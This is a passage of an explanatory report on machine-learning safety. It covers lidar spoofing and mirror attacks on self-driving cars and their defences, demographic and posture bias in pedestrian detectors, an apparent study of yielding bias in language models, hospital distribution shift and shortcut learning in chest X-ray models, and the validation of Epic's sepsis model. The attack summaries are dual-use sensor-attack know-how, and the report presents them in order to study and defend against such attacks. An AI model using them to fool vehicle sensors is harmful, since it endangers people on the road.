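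With fingerprinting, the sensor typically sends two pulses separated by a varying interval and accepts only echoes with the same interval. Many false pulses in quick succession can contain matching pairs by chance. A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match, but Sato and colleagues warn that sending twice as many pulses would double the laser power, which could harm people's eyes. Using more of the available power for the fingerprint would also shorten the sensor's range.

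Nonaka and colleagues designed a chip for a fingerprint that also varies the relative strength of the two pulses. If the sensor sends strengths A₁ and A₂ and a fraction α of each returns, the received ratio is

αA₁ / αA₂ = A₁ / A₂

Neither distance nor the target's colour affects the ratio, so the receiver can check it along with the interval. In an indoor test, this check preserved 73% of the point cloud under attack, compared with 0% without it. The researchers applied the check afterwards to data from two separate scans, so they have yet to show it working live. It also does not protect against an attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses.

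Yoshida and colleagues recover erased vehicles from the raw signal, which lidars usually discard after calculating distances. Many modern lidars fire several beams at once. An attacker's light reaches all the receivers in the same pattern, while real echoes differ according to what each beam hits. A neural network trained to separate the two recovered 92% of the erased vehicles in static scenes and 73% in driving scenes. This method requires a powerful processor and a lidar that outputs its raw signal. It also adds another learned component, trained entirely on simulated attacks, whose failures engineers would have to anticipate.

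Pulse fingerprints do not help if the false echo is the sensor's own light. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues used roadside mirrors to redirect a lidar's pulses onto other surfaces. The lidar calculates distance as if each pulse travels in a straight line, so a phantom object appeared behind the mirror, and a test vehicle run by Autoware braked for it.

In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) developed a software filter that looks for points that appear to be behind a large flat surface, where a solid board would block any real echo. On recordings of the mirror attack, it removed 96.31% of the phantom's points and left 99.99% of the other points untouched.

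### Comparison with cameras and radar

A laser aimed at a car's lidar does not necessarily affect its cameras or radar, so the car can check the lidar against them. But its designers have to decide what the car should do when the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either of two sensors detects an obstacle, an attacker must fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to make the car brake for an obstacle that isn't there. If it brakes only when both detect an obstacle, an attacker can hide a pedestrian by fooling just one.

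A network that combines lidar and camera data learns how much to rely on each, and it may depend heavily on lidar. LoGoNet missed every target in the 20° removal test, although the simulation altered only the lidar data. The test counted a vehicle as missed unless the predicted box closely matched its true position, so a camera might still reveal that something was there without locating it precisely enough to pass.

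Extra sensors add cost, and attackers can target them too. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes how lasers can create misleading patterns in camera images. Sato and colleagues therefore consider sensor fusion helpful but far from sufficient. They also recommend that cars check whether the lidar is working and slow down if it is not. Slowing down limits the harm from a missed obstacle, but it lets an attacker hold up traffic.

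### Checks against the car's own motion

Cars also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each scan to a map or to earlier scans. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) disrupted this matching in *SLAMSpoof*, causing position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in systems that relied on lidar alone. Their attack worked best in open areas with few buildings to match.

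A follow-up paper, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), extended the attack to streets and indoor spaces with many distinctive surfaces. In simulation, 87.2% of attempts produced an error of at least 3 metres, compared with 22.8% for the older method. In indoor experiments with an older lidar, the rate was close to 100%. These rates apply to the positioning component. The researchers expect the attack to be less effective against lidars with randomised timing.

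Their defence compares the lidar's estimate of the car's movement with measurements from motion sensors, which a laser cannot influence in this way. It calculates

D = w₁ × (error in direction) + w₂ × (error in speed)

where the weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each disagreement. When D exceeds a threshold, a runtime monitor discards the lidar position and estimates the car's position from the motion sensors until the attack ends. In simulation, the monitor detected 97% of the spoofing errors, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

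Position estimates from motion sensors drift over time, so the fallback suits short attacks better than long ones. The weights are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route. On an ordinary road, an error of only 0.29 metres can take a car out of its lane, so the monitor also needs testing against attacks that slowly build up a small error. Motion sensors do not detect other road users, so this check cannot reveal a pedestrian missing from the lidar data.

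## Pedestrian detectors that miss some people more than others

A pedestrian detector can miss people on an ordinary street even when no one is trying to fool it, and it may miss some groups much more often than others. People usually discuss this bias as a fairness problem, but it is also a safety defect, because the detector is more dangerous to the groups it misses most than its overall test score suggests.

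### How an average hides a group

A camera-based detector draws boxes around the people it finds and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers choose a threshold, discard the boxes that score below it and compare the rest with boxes drawn by human annotators. A pedestrian usually counts as detected if the area the two boxes share is at least half of the total area they cover. Recall is the share of pedestrians detected, and the miss rate is the remainder:

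miss rate = missed / (detected + missed) = 1 − recall

Suppose that 5% of pedestrians belong to a group that the detector finds 80% of the time, and that it finds everyone else 95.8% of the time. Overall recall is

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.958 ≈ 0.95

The detector finds 95% of pedestrians overall, but it misses 20% of the smaller group and 4.2% of everyone else. A developer who looks only at overall recall won't see that the detector misses members of the smaller group nearly five times as often. A developer trying to raise overall recall also has little reason to fix this disparity. Halving the smaller group's miss rate would raise overall recall by half a percentage point, about as much as reducing everyone else's miss rate from 4.2% to 3.7%.

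### Children and adults

Evidence of bias is strongest for age. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, tested the top 24 methods in a public ranking and found that all of them missed children more often than adults. Differences between men and women were not statistically significant.

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with eight neural networks, of which four were general object detectors and four specialised in pedestrians. The researchers used 8,311 street images from public driving datasets, and two annotators labelled the people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults.

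The table gives component-level miss rates on single images. The adult figures come from one of Li and colleagues' checks, which used a random 80% of the adults.

| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | General | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | General | 12.7% | 42.5% | 3.3 |
| RetinaNet | General | 14.3% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
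| MGAN | Pedestrian | 33.2% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 36.4% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 37.5% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| PRNet | Pedestrian | 44.4% | 61.3% | 1.4 |

The two most accurate detectors have the highest ratios. They are still the safest choice for children because they miss the fewest, but their overall scores are the least informative about how well they detect a child. A pedestrian appears in many successive images from a car's camera, so these rates do not translate directly into collisions.

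### A finding on skin tone that changed

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared how well eight versions of two standard detectors found lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians in BDD100K, a set of American driving images. It scored them by average precision, which reflects both missed people and false alarms across all confidence thresholds. When a detector's box had to overlap the annotator's by at least 75%, the scores averaged 67.1% for lighter skin and 55.9% for darker skin. At the usual 50% overlap, they averaged 92.0% and 91.4%.

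The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but placed their boxes less precisely around people with darker skin. A poorly placed box could distort the car's estimate of a person's distance, but it is less serious than no box. The test images contained only 100 people labelled as darker-skinned. By the researchers' cautious estimate, a score based on so few people could be off by 17 percentage points, more than the gap they found. All eight models showed the gap, but they were all tested on the same 100 people.

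The first version of the paper by Li and colleagues, from August 2023, reported a miss rate 7.52 percentage points higher for darker-skinned pedestrians. Almost all of that difference came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, with gaps of 30.71 and 28.03 points. The other six had an average gap of about 0.2 points. In the later version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the overall miss rate is 0.44 points higher for lighter-skinned pedestrians. The age gap changed little, from 19.67 to 20.14 points.

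Between the two versions, the miss rates for children changed for the general detectors but not for the four specialised ones. In the first version, YOLOX and RetinaNet had the same miss rate for darker-skinned people, 38.78%. That would be an odd coincidence for two different networks and may point to a processing error.

King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* still gives the old figure, a gap of just over 7.5%, and attributes it largely to training images that show more light-skinned people. The revised results no longer support a general claim that these detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often, although a particular detector still might.

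### Separating the causes

Size is a plausible reason for the age gap. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera, so a child 1.1 metres tall at 25 metres looks as tall as a 1.76-metre adult at 40 metres. A detector that can only detect people who appear at least that tall will find the child 15 metres later than the adult, a distance a car covers in about one second at 50 km/h. Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tended to have small bounding boxes. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would test the explanation more directly.

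In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested whether posture affects how often eight detectors miss pedestrians, using images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. At a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or a knee bent. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind. This second gap matters because someone crossing in front of a car usually appears side-on. Both gaps hardly changed when the researchers analysed only people more than 110 pixels tall, so small size cannot explain them.

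A detector's threshold affects the size of a gap. For YOLOv12-X, a recent general detector, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 51.3% and the gap between the two leg positions from 4.6 to 15.7 points. A lower threshold would reduce both, but it would also produce more false alarms, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. Developers can't set a separate threshold for children either, because the car would have to identify a pedestrian as a child before it had detected anyone.

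Darkness makes detection harder for everyone. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues reported that the average miss rate for adults rose from 21.7% by day to 41.9% at night. The miss rates for men and women were almost the same by day, but at night the rate for women was 3.5 percentage points higher. In the revised paper, the age gap is 22.45 points by day and 25.48 at night. Wilson and colleagues also checked whether lighting explained the skin-tone gap they had found. That gap remained in daylight and reversed at night, but only 15 of the people in the night images had darker skin.

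Labelling limits all these comparisons. When Wilson and colleagues tried to label skin tone in very small images, even the same annotator gave different labels on different occasions, so they kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. This made the labels more reliable but removed the distant and poorly visible people whom a detector is most likely to miss.

It is harder to test whether a shortage of training examples causes the age gap, because that requires training a new detector. Li and colleagues randomly removed up to 80% of the adults from their test images and found that the gap remained, which shows that it does not depend on the mix of people in the test. They did not retrain the detectors, so their result does not show whether the detectors saw too few children in training.

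### Retraining and reweighting

Wilson and colleagues retrained a detector on images containing about 3.5 lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned person. The smaller group therefore provided less information. It also had less influence on the parameters, because ordinary training gives each example the same weight in the average loss. The researchers changed only the influence, by multiplying the loss on darker-skinned people by a factor α.

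With α = 1, average precision at the strict 75% overlap was 59.8% for lighter skin and 53.5% for darker skin. With α = 3, the scores rose to 63.4% and 58.3%. The gap narrowed from 6.3 to 5.1 points, but repeated training runs with α = 3 varied by about three points for the darker-skinned group, so the narrowing could be due to chance. Larger factors did no better.

Targeted data can have a larger effect, though it may not help every group. Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained YOLOv12-S, a smaller general detector, on street images of pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap between the two leg positions fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points. A developer who measured only leg position would have judged the retraining a success and missed the second gap, which affects people crossing the road.

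Li and colleagues suggest brightening dark images and adding fairness constraints to training. They did not measure the effect of either.

### Cars with other sensors

All these detectors are research software that uses only camera images, whereas many self-driving cars also carry lidar and radar. Lidar supplies its own light, so it should depend much less on street lighting. But it may not remove the age gap, because a child is a small target for lidar too. A child with five-eighths of an adult's height and width would return about 40% as many lidar points at the same distance.

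Jie Zhang, who worked on the study with Li, argues that the results still apply to commercial cars. In a statement quoted in Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?*, Zhang said that manufacturers do not disclose the details of their software but usually build on "the same open source systems". That is a reason to test their cars, but it does not show that they have the same bias. A manufacturer can retrain an open-source network on its own data, and the altered road signs showed that results from academic networks can be poor predictors of how production cars behave.

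Many cars on sale have no lidar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces crashes in general but not in the dark. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* describes its follow-up tests of eight small SUVs, chosen to cover the range of designs. Some used only cameras, some combined a camera with radar, and one used only radar.

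A later IIHS test found a bias linked to clothing. Three cars drove at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road in dark or dimly lit conditions. According to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it only once. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, which people wear to be seen. These results are for the whole system, including the brakes. They show that a car on sale can fail consistently for one kind of pedestrian, though not that production cars miss children.

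The public evidence on robotaxis comes from leaked documents. In 2023, The Intercept obtained internal safety papers from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary whose cars had lidar and radar as well as cameras. InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue* quotes a warning in one of them that the cars "may not exercise additional care around children". In one test, a car recognised a child-sized dummy but still hit it at 28 mph, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. Cruise disputed that its cars failed to detect children or take appropriate care around them.

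The failure in the Cruise test came after detection, so a better detector alone would not have prevented it. Cruise's engineers thought the cars might need to tell children from adults to take more care around children. A lower speed limit around schools, stored in the car's map, would provide some of that care without requiring the car to tell them apart.

Bias can also affect the decision whether to stop for a pedestrian. In US studies, Black pedestrians waited 32% longer for drivers to yield. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, looked for similar behaviour in language models, which developers are starting to use for driving decisions. They had a vision-language model describe photographs of real pedestrians about to cross, and checked the descriptions by hand. They kept 3,157 descriptions, then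 changed only what the text said about the pedestrian.

Qwen-3, a model small enough to run in a car, chose to stop in 92% of scenes that did not mention the pedestrian's sex, 61% of those with a woman and 10% of those with a paralysed person. It may have treated paralysis as a sign that the person would not cross, although the description indicated that they would. GPT-4o, which is much larger, almost always chose to stop, and its rate differed between groups by about half a percentage point or less. None of the models was driving a car, but the test shows that a system could detect everyone equally well and still yield to some people less often.

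### The cost of testing rare groups

A manufacturer could stop relying on the average and set a requirement for each group:

miss rate of group g ≤ r, for every group g

It would then need enough evidence about every group. If wheelchair users at night make up 0.1% of the pedestrians a test fleet meets, collecting 3,000 examples would require about 3 million pedestrians. By the rule of three, 3,000 examples without a miss would support the claim that the miss rate for that group is at most one in 1,000. At the same 0.1% rate, Khoshkdahan and colleagues' large collection would contain only about 195 such people.

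Each added condition shrinks the group further. When Li and colleagues compared rainy and dry weather, every miss rate for children in the rain was a multiple of 5%, which suggests there were only about 20 children. Cascade R-CNN missed 25% of them. If that was five out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from 9% to 49%.

Comparing two groups also takes many examples. Wilson and colleagues estimated that confirming a five-point gap in average precision would require 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people, all large enough in the image to label. They knew of no academic driving dataset that big.

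Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent comparisons on an unbiased detector at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will show a significant difference. A stricter significance level reduces this risk, but detecting real bias then requires even more data.

The 3 million figure applies to pedestrians met in ordinary driving. A developer can reduce it by searching existing recordings for wheelchair users or by staging encounters with volunteers and dummies. Staged tests are cheaper, but 3,000 runs past one dummy on one track cover far less variety than 3,000 people on real streets. The developer also has to think of the group in advance, and while most would think of children, few would think of people wearing reflective strips.

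## Chest X-ray models that fail at another hospital

Testing a medical model on every group of patients at one hospital may not reveal how well it will work at another. The second hospital may have sicker patients, scanners from another manufacturer, or radiologists who are quicker to report a disease. These differences are called distribution shifts. Chest X-rays are convenient for studying them because several hospitals have published large collections of images with diagnoses.

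### Three forms of distribution shift

Let x be an X-ray and y the diagnosis, which is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise. P(x, y) describes how often each combination of image and diagnosis occurs at the hospital that supplied the training data, and P′(x, y) does the same for the hospital that uses the model. There are two ways to split such a distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

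In a covariate shift, the inputs change but a given image still means the same thing:

P′(x) ≠ P(x)  and  P′(y | x) = P(y | x)

A chest X-ray model might fail at another hospital because the patients there are older than those it was trained on. The link between image and disease still holds, but the model may have seen few X-rays of older patients from which to learn it.

In a label shift, the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same:

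P′(y) ≠ P(y)  and  P′(x | y) = P(x | y)

In a concept shift, the link between image and diagnosis changes:

P′(y | x) ≠ P(y | x), by more than a change in P(y) would explain

One hospital may record pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentions it as a possibility, while another records it only when the radiologist is confident.

Label shift can make a model much less useful even if it reads images as well as before. Call the share of patients who are ill π. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. The chance that a flagged patient is really ill is

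sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

Suppose a model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. If 30% of 1,000 patients are ill, the model flags 270 of the 300 ill patients and 70 of the 700 healthy ones, so 79% of its positive results are correct. If only 2% are ill, it flags 18 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so 16% of its positive results are correct.

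A hospital that knows its own disease rate π′ can correct for a pure label shift without retraining the model. It multiplies the odds of disease by

[π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

In the example, this factor is about 0.048. It turns odds of 3.86 (a probability of 79%) into odds of 0.18 (16%). The correction fails if anything else has changed, and hospitals usually differ in several ways.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, compared 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Most images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while Indiana University's network supplied only images of outpatients. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images also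 counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had only raised the possibility. All three forms of shift were therefore probably present.

The researchers set a separate threshold for each hospital system so that their model found at least 95% of pneumonia cases. A positive result was then right 49% of the time at Mount Sinai and 1.3% of the time in Indiana. Most of the difference comes from Indiana's lower rate of pneumonia. If the model had kept its Mount Sinai sensitivity and specificity in Indiana, a positive result there would still have been right just under 2% of the time.

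### A pneumonia model that could recognise the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained this model on images from Mount Sinai and from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the pneumonia rate was 1.2%. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect model.

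The model's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. But when the training hospitals were tested separately, the AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, so much of the 0.931 seems to have come from telling the two hospitals apart.

A rule that ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient shows how this works. Judging by the pneumonia rates, about 92% of the ill patients in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of these two shares:

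(0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule. A network they trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both places. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

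These results show that a model could have used the hospital as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. To test whether models do this, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how these cases were divided between the hospitals.

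| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When a patient's hospital did not help predict the disease, the model did equally well in both tests. As the hospital became more predictive, the AUC rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. It appeared to fall in Indiana, but this is less certain because the test there included only 39 pneumonia cases.

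A model trained and used at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart with no errors. Pneumonia was more common among ward patients (41.1%) than emergency patients (32.8%), so a model could use the scanner to help predict pneumonia. The researchers noticed the differences only when they looked through the images by hand.

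### Shortcuts that survive a test elsewhere

During the pandemic, many teams reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) traced such models' answers back to parts of the image. They found that the models relied on features unrelated to the disease, and that models which looked accurate failed at new hospitals. Developers had often taken the positive and negative images from different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the label, as the metal token could at Mount Sinai.

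DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good result at another hospital does not rule out shortcuts, because the same shortcut may work there too. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that learned to detect the tube could pass tests at any hospital where the images include treated patients. It would miss collapsed lungs in new emergency patients, who do not have a tube yet and need the diagnosis most.

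*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks built to detect particular shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness or contrast between positive and negative images. The networks detected both in COVIDx, an early public collection from computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. This is good evidence that careful data collection can prevent known shortcuts, but the curated collections may contain others that the networks weren't built to detect.

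### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even without an obvious flaw in the data, training can produce many different models with the same test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. If R_P(f) is the error rate of model f on ordinary test data and R_Q(f) its error rate under changed conditions, two models f₁ and f₂ may satisfy

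R_P(f₁) = R_P(f₂)  and  R_Q(f₁) ≠ R_Q(f₂)

One of their illustrations is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate β − γ, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and γ is the rate at which people recover. If early data show growth of 0.1 per day, the pair β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 fits, and so does β = 0.6 and γ = 0.5. But the first pair implies that about 80% of the population will eventually catch the disease, and the second only about 31%. More data from the early phase would not show which pair is right.

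Neural networks have millions of parameters, so their training data leave far more of their behavior undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same medical imaging networks several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models performed about equally well on ordinary test images, but their accuracy diverged in stress tests, which use deliberately chosen conditions, such as eye photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. For skin photographs, the differences appeared between skin types.

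A developer who picks the model with the best ordinary score therefore leaves its behaviour under those conditions to chance. Stress tests can help developers choose between models, but only for conditions that someone has thought to test. This problem is different from the non-robust features that attackers exploit, because two equally accurate models can disagree even on unaltered images.

### Missed illness in under-served groups

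Bias and distribution shift interact, because a change of hospital may affect some patients more than others. Many X-ray models have an output called "no finding", which means that the image looks healthy. The underdiagnosis rate for a group g is the share of its ill members who receive that answer:

P(model answers "no finding" | patient is ill and belongs to g)

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured how often models missed disease in three large X-ray datasets and a fourth that drew on several sources. The models consistently underdiagnosed under-served groups, such as female, Black and low-income patients, which could delay their treatment.

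A model can miss a larger share of the ill patients in one group without having used a shortcut. Suppose a disease is rarer among younger patients, and a model's probabilities are accurate for every age. An ambiguous image from a young patient will then get a lower probability than a similar one from an old patient. With one threshold for everyone, the model will tend to miss a larger share of the young patients who are ill. Researchers have to look inside the models to find out whether shortcuts contribute to the difference.

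Yang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), using six X-ray collections with widely different disease rates. Effusion is fluid around the lungs, and pneumothorax is a collapsed lung.

| Collection | Location | Images | Effusion | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Boston | 357,167 | 20.0% | 3.4% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 38.6% | 8.7% |
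| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | no label | 28.4% |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 7.5% | 0.7% |

The researchers used six training methods to train 3,456 models on the Boston images to identify effusion, pneumothorax, an enlarged heart or "no finding". For diseases, they defined unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients missed, and for "no finding" as the difference in underdiagnosis rates. The gap between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 reached 30 percentage points.

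To measure how much a model encoded about a patient's age, sex or race, the researchers froze the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, then trained a simple classifier to predict the trait from those numbers. Models that encoded more about a trait tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex.

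This is consistent with models using demographic traits as shortcuts, but a model can encode a trait without using it. Yang and colleagues point out that some traits, such as sex in breast cancer, are causes of disease, so removing all information about them would sometimes be a mistake.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

Several training methods reduced the gaps in Boston with little loss of AUC. One, DANN, trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal numbers, and trains the first network to prevent this. For enlarged hearts, DANN and another method closed an age gap of about 20 percentage points.

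For "no finding", however, models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in how accurate their probabilities were. This trade-off is partly mathematical, because a model generally cannot equalise both when disease rates differ between groups.

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on the other five collections. Models with a higher AUC in Boston generally also had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere less reliably. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and weakly positive in three. It was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, where models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so the results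 on race come from a single pair of American hospitals.

A change of hospital can create a gap even when a model gets worse for everyone. For two groups g₁ and g₂ with error rates e,

new gap = old gap + (change in e for g₁ − change in e for g₂)

One model trained at Stanford underdiagnosed women and men at almost the same rate there. In Boston, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Nobody could have seen this gap in the Stanford results. A developer would need at least some data from Boston, broken down by sex, to detect it.

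When developers have no data from the new hospital, they can choose the model that encodes the least about patients' traits. Across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and trait, Yang and colleagues found that this gave smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. The method helps developers choose between candidate models, but it does not guarantee a fair result at any particular hospital.

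Newer and larger models have not removed the gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model trained on images and text. On the Boston images, its underdiagnosis rates for women aged 18–40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. Groups in which the model missed more illness generally had fewer false alarms, so part of the gap may come from where the threshold falls for each group rather than from a poorer ability to read their images.

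The evidence on overall accuracy is more encouraging. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity at new sites, but sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests. These models mainly produced more false alarms, which wastes doctors' time but is usually less dangerous than missing a disease. Training on data from several centres helped, and the experiment with Mount Sinai and the NIH suggests that it helps most when the disease is about equally common at each centre.

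### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Models that use patient records instead of images have the same problems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that each hour of delayed treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, built a model that calculates a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Epic developed it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

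In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals were using, on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (1,709), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Only about 12% of those alerts were correct. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given antibiotics in time.

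Part of the disagreement with Epic came from a concept shift. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so this input, like the chest tube, improves the model's measured accuracy without giving the doctor an earlier warning.

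Michigan was one hospital system, and results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The second version outperformed the first at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The table shows what each site would need to do to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

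| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. With Emory's threshold, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the test.

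The results do not show how the new version performs without local tuning, or whether it saves lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### Rules for updating a medical model

Local tuning can correct a model after a shift, but it is difficult to regulate because regulators authorise a device based on tests of a particular version. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application for a change that could significantly affect safety. A law passed in 2022 lets manufacturers seek approval for certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

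The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the manufacturer use the plan to describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. A plan for a pneumonia model might allow retraining on images from new scanners if each new version reaches a stated sensitivity on a fixed set of test images. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new application.

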